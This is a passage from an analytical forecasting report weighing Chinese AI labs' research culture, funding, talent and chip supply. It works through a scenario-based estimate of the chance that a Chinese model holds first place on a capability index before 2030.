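Yao argued at the Beijing panel that people in China tend to choose problems already known to be solvable. Pre-training a large model is very hard, he said, but once someone has proved that it can be done, a Chinese team can work it out within months. Few people in China want to explore long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends), because nobody knows how to do these things or whether they are possible.

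He also thought Chinese companies gave too much weight to rankings, while DeepSeek cared more about doing what was right and how a model felt to use. He added that Claude might not come first in programming rankings, but everyone knew it was among the most usable models.

Rankings can discourage risk-taking. Suppose a team can spend six months on either a known method that will certainly raise its model's score by 3 points or an untested one with a 10 percent chance of raising it by 50. The untested method would add 5 points on average, so a company that could make this choice many times should prefer it. But a manager whose next model has to move up the rankings would choose the known method, because the untested one fails nine times out of ten.

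Chinese models tend to perform worse on private tests than on public ones, which fits Yao's complaint. But American companies chase rankings too. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on Arena with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released to the public.

Yao qualified his argument. He thought research culture might differ more among American labs than between American and Chinese ones, and that it varied just as much within China. He also attributed part of the gap to Chinese companies starting this kind of work in 2023, a year after OpenAI. By that count, they had three years of experience to OpenAI's four when the panel met. In January 2031 they will have eight to OpenAI's nine, so the later start should matter much less.

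DeepSeek's history fits both explanations. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* points out that Liang decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular, and finds some use in the cliché that America innovates and China imitates. But willingness to go first has been rare in America too, where several companies also followed OpenAI. Google invented the transformer but released its chatbot after ChatGPT, and other American companies released reasoning models only after o1.

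The variation among labs matters for the panel's question because China needs only one company to lead, and that company can be bold even if most others are cautious. Gul suggests that China's equivalent of OpenAI might be many challengers, each ahead in a different area. Having many challengers improves China's chance of a discovery only if they try different things, and by Liang's account they mostly don't.

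Some of them have since said they are working on the problems Yao named. Tang listed memory and continual learning among Zhipu's aims for 2026. Wu, Denain and Ho found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) that Zhipu was also hiring for a unit that explores new model designs. Liang told investors that continual learning was the problem to solve first, but admitted that nobody, including DeepSeek, had a method that worked.

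These plans count against the claim that Chinese companies avoid open problems, though a company can state an aim without pursuing it. The evidence from hiring is mixed. DeepSeek advertised about 150 jobs in September 2026, all in engineering and none in research, according to *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026). But a company can build up its engineering without cutting its research, and DeepSeek had recruited more broadly in June.

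### Chinese methods that others adopted

If Chinese researchers only improved on foreign ideas, few of their own methods would have spread abroad. Several have.

| Method | Where it came from | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it | Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, 2015 | The original transformer and nearly all language models since |
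| Rotary position embedding, which tells a model where each token is in the text | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 | Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss |
| Group relative policy optimisation, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question | DeepSeek, 2024 | Nvidia's Nemotron models and many university projects |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses the attention cache | DeepSeek, 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the French company Mistral |

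The list covers only methods that adopters have said they used, so it may leave out important cases at the more secretive American companies. Nothing on it from the past five years changed the field as much as reasoning models did. Rotary position embedding nearly meets the earlier test for a major method, since Google and OpenAI have both used it. But it is one component of a model, and no company took the lead because of it.

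Four researchers who had all studied at universities in mainland China invented residual connections, which made it practical to train very deep neural networks. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that Chinese culture prevents basic discoveries. But the four were working for an American company that gave them time for research, which suggests that the employer mattered more than the country.

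*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), a study of American biologists by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, supports this reading. It compared scientists on long grants that tolerated early failure with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter grants with stricter reviews. The first group produced about twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations, and also more papers that flopped. Both groups worked in the same country and field, so national culture can't explain the difference.

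### Who pays for risky ideas

Lin blamed investors as well as researchers. He recalled that wealthy Americans put money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and thought wealthy Chinese would have chosen something safer.

Private AI investment in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's $9.3 billion, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 index. These figures overstate the difference in total funding because they leave out what ByteDance and Alibaba spend from their own revenue, and much Chinese funding comes from the state. Investment also depends on how much money investors have, not only on how much risk they accept.

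The terms of Chinese investments are better evidence for Lin's view. The Financial Times, citing a Shanghai law firm, reported in 2024 that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals had redemption clauses. These let investors demand their money back if, for example, the company fails to list its shares by a certain date. In some cases the founder is personally liable. Even an adventurous founder has good reason to prefer a proven method if they could lose their home when the company fails.

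Electric cars are a less clear example than Lin suggested. Once Tesla had shown that people would buy them, Chinese investors and local governments financed hundreds of carmakers, most of which failed. The city of Hefei led a 7-billion-yuan rescue of NIO in 2020, when the company was close to running out of cash. These backers accepted a high risk of losing their money, but the technology was already proven. Yao describes a similar pattern in AI, where Chinese companies compete fiercely over methods that others have shown to work.

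Experiments don't support a simple contrast between bold Americans and cautious Chinese either. Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber, in *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions* (1999), asked students in both countries to choose between safe and risky options. The Chinese students took more risk with investments, although both groups had predicted that the Americans would. Hsee and Weber suggested that Chinese students could count on relatives to help if they lost money. Students' answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence about billionaires, but the wrong predictions are a reason not to rely on impressions, including Lin's.

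### Whether younger people take more risks

Lin and Tang both told the panel that younger Chinese researchers were bolder. Lin, who was born in the early 1990s, said his team included many people born after 2000 and their willingness to take risks was growing. Tang thought China now had a group of clever people, including Lin and Yao, who dared to do very risky things.

Surveys in many countries find that young adults are more willing to take risks than older ones, but this could be an effect of age rather than generation. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, in *Risk Attitudes across the Life Course* (2017), followed the same people in Germany and the Netherlands for years and found that they became more cautious as they aged. If the same happens in China, Lin's young colleagues are bold partly because they are young, and people like Tang may have been just as bold at 25. To show that the generations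 differ, a survey would have to compare 25-year-olds today with 25-year-olds twenty years ago.

One Chinese study comes closer to such a test, and its result goes against Lin and Tang. In *Little Emperors* (2013), Lisa Cameron and colleagues had about 400 Beijing residents play games for money. Some were born just before China introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and others just after. Those born under the policy took fewer risks and were less competitive. Most urban Chinese born in the 1990s and 2000s also grew up as only children, but in a much richer country, which may have had the opposite effect. The participants were also ordinary residents, while Lin and Tang were talking about people who chose to work in AI.

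Chinese AI companies employ unusually young people. Wu and colleagues found that their job postings asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, while American ones asked for 5.5. The Chinese average counts campus recruitment as zero years, and the average among Chinese postings that stated a figure was 3.4. Lambert found that students did much of the core work at every lab he visited, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offered no internships.

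Students have fewer fixed ideas about what should work, and Lambert thinks this lets them switch methods quickly. But a new graduate rarely has the standing to insist on a project that could produce nothing for two years. Some technical leaders he met doubted that research culture would change soon, because that would require China to redesign its education and incentives. An employee of one of the labs replied to his article that a strong engineering culture helped with speed but might not be enough to build superintelligence.

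Young people outside the labs are also starting businesses. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a group in their twenties who met in a living room near Hangzhou to learn to build software with AI. Some called themselves one-person companies. Unemployment in their generation is 18.9 percent, so starting a business may be less risky than it looks, because they have no secure job to give up. Running a one-person company is also very different from the kind of research Yao had in mind.

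### Where the researchers train and work

Judging by DeepSeek, China seems to depend less on researchers who have worked in America for daring research than many Americans assumed. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an analysis of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. With the other 85 included, the share would be between 41 percent, if all of them had been abroad, and 65 percent, if none had.

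The people at the centre of DeepSeek are more international. Only 10 of the 31 who appear on all seven papers belong to the group with purely Chinese careers. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* reports that these researchers were also well established before DeepSeek became famous, and that they averaged over 1,500 citations in 2025. The 80 contributors with any American affiliation had the most citations of all, and most of them now work in China. Citations show that other researchers used someone's work, not that it was risky, and DeepSeek's success has raised their citation counts.

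The share of the world's top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the figures in Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma attributes the shift partly to the appeal of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot and partly to conditions that push researchers away from the United States.

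Yet few established researchers have left America. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there and 10 had gone to China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*.

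Both findings can be true, because most of the shift comes from new researchers. If a tenth of America's top researchers moved to China every six years, about 5 percent would move in three years. That would lower the American share by 2.3 percentage points, but it fell by 12.2. Even the 2.3 is probably too high, because researchers from other countries are less likely to move to China. The Carnegie Endowment article that reported the 87 also cites limited data suggesting that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers never went to America. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019.

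The people who do return can have an influence out of proportion to their number. KrASIA cites Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot, and Yao himself, who came to Tencent from OpenAI. Both have seen from the inside how an American lab decides which uncertain projects to support. More may follow, because *China AI Atlas*, a website that infers researchers' careers from their publications, suggests that they often decide to return seven to ten years after their doctorate.

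China attracts far fewer people from elsewhere. For every 30 Chinese researchers doing AI work in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners, which could reduce the American advantage. Altogether, the data show that China has plenty of people able to do original work, but not what those people choose to work on.

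### Caution or too few chips

Chinese companies may avoid uncertain projects simply because they can't afford a failure. Suppose testing a new idea takes one large training run, and the idea has a 10 percent chance of working. A company that can afford ten such runs, each on a different idea, has a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a company that can afford only one has a 90 percent chance of having nothing to release. The second company would be sensible to copy a proven method even if its staff were just as willing to take risks.

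If this explains the caution, Chinese companies with more chips should take more risks. Wu and colleagues found some support for that in the job postings. ByteDance and Alibaba were hiring for robotics and wearable devices as well as language models, while startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot kept to language models and products built on them. But a company can enter more markets without trying less certain research. Yao singled out DeepSeek, which had few chips until this spring, for ignoring rankings, and the people Lambert met at other labs admired its research judgement most.

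A shortage of chips should also discourage ideas that need many chips more than ideas that need few. Liang told investors that exploratory research uses very few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip, where anyone can reach in and nobody knows who will pull out something good. Barnett's estimate that about half of the innovations he studied could have been developed on eight H100s supports him. Universities can do some of this work too. Tang said that a few years ago companies had ten thousand chips for every one at a university, but that the gap had since shrunk to perhaps tenfold. If few people in China explore continual learning even though the early work needs few chips, a lack of chips can't be the whole reason.

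Liang also reportedly blamed a shortage of compute for China's gaps in talent. This seems to contradict his view that exploration needs few chips, but both could be true if chips matter mainly after someone has had an idea. A small experiment can show that a method is promising, but it takes a large one to show that it works at the frontier, and ambitious researchers want to work where they can run both. A company short of chips would then have enough ideas but be unable to test many of them at scale. Its researchers would also get less practice in judging which small results will hold up in larger experiments.

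Lin's complaint about delivery work suggests that the chip shortage also leaves researchers less time for research. When a company uses most of its chips to serve customers, its researchers usually spend much of their time on that work too.

These explanations imply different speeds of change. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2031, so education reform in China would come too late to affect the forecast. More chips would help sooner, but China's supply will stay tight for years. The quickest change would be for one or two of the companies with the most chips to free a group of researchers from pressure to serve customers and climb rankings, as DeepSeek reportedly does with far fewer chips. ByteDance and Alibaba have the resources to do that now, and if they don't, a chip shortage will be a weaker excuse for them than for any other Chinese company.

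## Turning the evidence into a probability: a worked estimate

The event to forecast in this example is Chinese models holding first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for at least three consecutive months before the end of 2029. The leading Chinese model can change during that time. This condition is easier to meet than the sustained lead defined earlier, which requires six months on two rankings, but its deadline is a year sooner. The lead would have to begin by the end of September 2029, about 2.8 years away.

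The calculation is illustrative. Most of its inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the result.

### How often followers pass leaders

American companies have made every model that has topped the index since 2023, according to Epoch AI. They have often taken the lead from each other, but it has never left the country. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that have not happened yet, gives the chance of at least one in the next m years after n years without any:

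chance = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With four years behind us and three ahead, the rule gives 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent. This is too high for a good starting point, because the rule initially treats every yearly rate as equally likely. In January 2023, it would have given China a 50 percent chance of taking the lead within a year.

Other technologies give a second base rate. Yao based his optimism on such cases, and the four below are the ones people mention most.

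| Technology | Chinese challenger | When China passed the leader | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Huawei, founded in 1987 | 2012, by revenue | 25 |
| Solar cells | Suntech, founded in 2001 | About 2008, by national output | 7 |
| Electric cars | BYD, first fully electric car in 2010 | 2025, by annual sales | 15 |
| Advanced chips | SMIC, founded in 2000 | Not yet | 26 so far |

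That makes three overtakes in 73 years of trying, or a chance of about 4 percent a year and 12 percent over three years. But these companies started from almost nothing, and Chinese AI developers are already close behind. Counting only the second half of each period doubles the annual rate and raises the three-year chance to about 22 percent.

The three successes are poor matches for the event because they concern sales and output. Solar buyers will accept a slightly less efficient panel if it is cheap, but the index does not count price. Chinese solar companies could also import the machines they needed, and Huawei could buy American chips until 2019. Advanced chips are the closest match, because their frontier keeps moving and export controls block the best equipment. ITIF's *China ‘Closing Gap’ With West In AI* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a study of ten industries, with China ahead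 in nuclear power, level in electric cars and batteries, and behind in semiconductors.

The analyst Patrick Moorhead says in MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* that the idea of China staying far behind, even in chips, "flies in the face of history". He may be right in the long run, but the question here is whether China can overtake the United States within a few years. The consultancy HFS Research cites an Australian tracker in which China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies. The tracker counts influential research papers, so a country can lead in it without making the best products.

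### Four scenarios

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a gap of 8.7 points. If the American record keeps rising by 14 points a year, Chinese models need to gain about 17 points a year (14 + 8.7 ÷ 2.8) to catch up over the 2.8 years to September 2029. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, Moonshot 13.8, OpenAI 14.3 and Anthropic at least 18.1. Z.ai's estimated pace is close to what is needed, but Anthropic's is faster.

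Keeping the lead would also be hard. Between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, the record changed hands six times, about every 43 days on average, and no model kept it for three months. Chinese companies would therefore have to keep the lead through about two further records. If they had an even chance of setting each one, they would keep the lead 25 percent of the time. Two separate attempts would give them a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75²). The calculation uses 40 percent, or 60 percent if the lead comes from a new method that rivals first have to work out.

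| Scenario | Probability | Chinese model reaches first place | Chinese models keep it for three months | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold | 45% | 15% | 40% | 2.7% |
| Controls tighten | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Controls loosen | 15% | 40% | 40% | 2.4% |
| A new method resets the race | 15% | 30% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Total | 100% | | | 8.3% |

In the first scenario, the rules of December 2026 stay roughly as they are, including the limits on remote access, and some smuggling continues. In the second, Congress passes the chip bills and American companies make distillation much harder. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that such steps could give America a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028.

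If controls loosen, Chinese companies can buy Blackwell-class chips in large numbers. The chips would have to arrive by about mid-2028 to leave time to install them and train a leading model. Anthropic warns of China "even overtaking America" if Washington fails to act, but its detailed scenario for that case still has Chinese models a few months behind in 2028. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that weak enforcement will shrink the American lead to almost nothing by 2030. Both organizations want stricter controls, so they have no reason to play down the danger. The chance that China overtakes the United States if controls loosen therefore seems well below even.

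The last scenario is a discovery that makes today's models and chips much less of an advantage, whatever happens to the controls. Reasoning models were a major new method but didn't put a Chinese company in the lead, so discoveries like this should be rarer than major discoveries in general. China has more companies that could find such a method, but American companies have more compute to develop it.

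The total of 8.3 percent is below the base rates from other technologies, mainly because those overtakes were easier. It is also below the 20 percent that Lin treated as optimistic, though he was talking about a stricter event with a later deadline. In May 2026, traders in Polymarket's betting market *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* gave a Chinese model an 8 percent chance of leading Arena's ranking at the end of the year. Only a few thousand dollars were at stake, so the similar figure is weak support for this estimate.

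### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one assumption in the calculation.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Tightening is twice as likely, and holding less likely | 7.3% |
| Loosening is twice as likely, and holding less likely | 9.8% |
| A new method is twice as likely, and everything else less likely | 10.0% |
| A Chinese model is twice as likely to reach first place if controls hold | 11.0% |
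| Chinese models are twice as likely to keep the lead in the first three scenarios | 13.9% |
| A lead of any length counts | 18.5% |

The three-month requirement matters most, since it cuts the probability by more than half.

Doubling the probability we assign to looser or tighter controls changes the estimate by less than two percentage points. Learning which policy the United States adopts would change it a lot. Leaving new methods aside, China's chance of overtaking is 2 percent if controls tighten and 16 percent if they loosen.

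### When AI speeds up AI research

The calculation assumes that American progress stays steady, but progress could accelerate because AI now does much of the work in AI research. According to Anthropic's figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

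A better model can do more of the research that leads to the next one. AI models that do research run on chips, so a company with 20 times as many chips can run 20 times as many of them and test more of their ideas. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in methods and then a lasting lead. RAND describes a similar process in the wider economy, where a leader reinvests its earnings from AI and the gap keeps growing.

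How far this goes depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, r. Suppose AI does all the research. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. The estimates they cite for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

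Such an acceleration could put China many more index points behind even if its lag stayed at eight months. At 14 points a year, an eight-month lag is a gap of about 9 points, and at ten times that speed it is about 93. Chinese developers would speed up too, eight months after the Americans, but they could overtake them only by improving even faster than the Americans do.

AI research has not reached that stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would begin to accelerate by itself if each extra index point made AI researchers at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9 percent, though it seems to be rising. Even at 9 percent per point, an 8.7-point lead would make American researchers 1.09^8.7, or about 2.1, times as productive as Chinese researchers who used only Chinese models.

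In practice the advantage is smaller, because Chinese researchers also use American models. If the best model they could get was 2 points behind what American researchers had, the advantage would be 1.09², or about 1.2 times. DeepSeek also wants its own models to speed up its research. According to the unconfirmed transcript in The Low Down, Liang told investors that the first goal of its next model was to be useful to DeepSeek itself.

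### Reasons the lead might not compound

Diminishing returns could stop the acceleration. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The estimates of r for AI rest on limited data, and they apply only once AI does all the research. Some steps are also hard to speed up. For example, a large training run can take three months or more.

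A shortage of compute for experiments could slow it too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra research labour can replace compute. It can in one model, but in another, where experiments grow along with the largest models, extra labour adds almost nothing without more compute. The second result makes a runaway American lead less likely, but it doesn't help China much, since the company with more chips can still run more experiments.

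AI Futures Project takes a middle position and estimates that a thousand times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that it would hardly matter if China had two to four times America's talent. That seems too dismissive, because if the same relationship held for smaller increases, four times the researchers would make progress 1.9 times as fast.

Leaks and published papers also limit how far a leader can get ahead. AI Futures Project thinks they are why the big companies are all within about a year of each other. The American companies provide a small test of this. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI, especially in coding agents, the tool that speeds up AI research most. In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed Anthropic's Fable 5.1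 on the index, so an early lead in automated research did not keep growing. However, OpenAI had at least as much compute as Anthropic, and no Chinese company does.

China may have a feedback loop of its own. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that putting AI into factories produces data that improves the models, and that chip controls hardly affect this. Such data should help most with robots and industrial software, and less with gaining a lead on the index, which mostly tests work done on a computer.

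American companies might also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting danger thresholds for automated research in advance. A company that crossed one would move resources to other work, such as serving more users. Neither proposal has taken effect.

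Holding models back would affect the index more directly, because the index counts only models with public results. scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding models back, partly because the law on releasing models with dangerous skills was unclear. If American companies released nothing better than GPT-6 Astra, Chinese developers would need about seven and a half months of normal progress to make up 8.7 points. A year-long pause could therefore give China its three-month lead while the best models in the world were still American but unreleased.

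Both possibilities belong in the estimate. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that research speeds up enough to cut China's chance to 2 percent, and a 5 percent chance of a long American pause that raises it to 60 percent. The original 8.3 percent applies the rest of the time:

0.65 × 8.3 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 9.0 percent

The two changes nearly cancel out, but a third of the new total comes from a pause in releases, which most people would not call being overtaken. The changes are also linked, because a frightening acceleration is the most likely reason for a pause. If the chance of a pause were 10 percent and the chance of acceleration stayed the same, the total would be 11.6 percent.

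### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how close Chinese models would get. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a probability of 83 percent in response to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and the site settled the question as "yes" in May 2024, 19 months before the deadline. But in late November 2024, the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* was only 24 percent that a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three. DeepSeek's R1 did so within three months, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. This doesn't prove that the 24 percent forecast was wrong, since events with that probability should happen about a quarter of the time.

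Forecasters were too optimistic about China's compute. In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), the median estimate was that China would need 11.6 months to match a Western training run of 10²⁶ operations, with only a 25 percent chance of needing more than about 16. Epoch AI estimates that the American model Grok 3 passed that level by February 2025. Twenty-two months later, no Chinese model is publicly known to have reached it. To do so, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training text, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chinese developers still came closer to their American rivals than expected, with less compute than expected, which is a reason not to base the forecast on chip counts alone.

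Axios reported that before July 2026, Americans commonly thought China was six to twelve months behind, and CAISI's estimate of eight months was within that range. K3 then came out four and a half months behind, which made that view look badly out of date. The view was wrong for part of the summer, but by December the lag was back to seven to nine months and it was roughly right again.

Forecasts that China would not take a lasting lead have held up so far. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that China was unlikely to surpass America sustainably by 2030 but might do so "at times and in certain sectors", as K3 has in web development. AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028, a slightly smaller gap than the current one. It also expected China to start concentrating its chips in one national project in 2026. No such project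 is publicly known, and in May Liang was still complaining that too many companies were sharing the country's resources.

The State of AI Report has marked all three of its predictions of Chinese success as hits, but its standard is sometimes low. It counted a "significant research breakthrough" in 2019 because Chinese labs had won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes.

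### Common errors

A forecaster should wait for at least two or three flagship releases, from more than one company, before concluding that the pace has changed. People often draw that conclusion from one release. When R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, China seemed to have almost caught up, but OpenAI released o3 in April, and Chinese developers took more than nine months to pass it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale after K3. One test coming soon is when Chinese models reach 161 points, the estimated level of Mythos Preview. scaling01's trend lines project March 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to June 2027.

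A shrinking gap also doesn't mean that China is about to overtake the United States. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*, but a narrow gap can last for years. If a gap of 8 points halves every year, it is still 1 point after three years. The Next Web reports an American lead of at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023 and 2.7 percent in March 2026. A straight line through these figures, which come from different tests, reaches zero in September 2026, but American companies were moving ahead again at that time. Copying the leader also helps less as the follower catches up.

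The last error is to count the same evidence twice. K3's release produced a first place in web development, a smaller gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures and a correct prediction for the State of AI Report. Suppose a forecaster starts at 8 percent and thinks K3 justifies doubling the odds of a Chinese lead. The probability should rise to about 15 percent. If the forecaster instead doubles the odds for each of the three results, as if they were separate evidence, the probability rises to 41 percent.

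The same mistake can make a forecast too low. Lin already had the chip shortage in mind when he gave 20 percent, so lowering his figure because of the shortage counts it twice.
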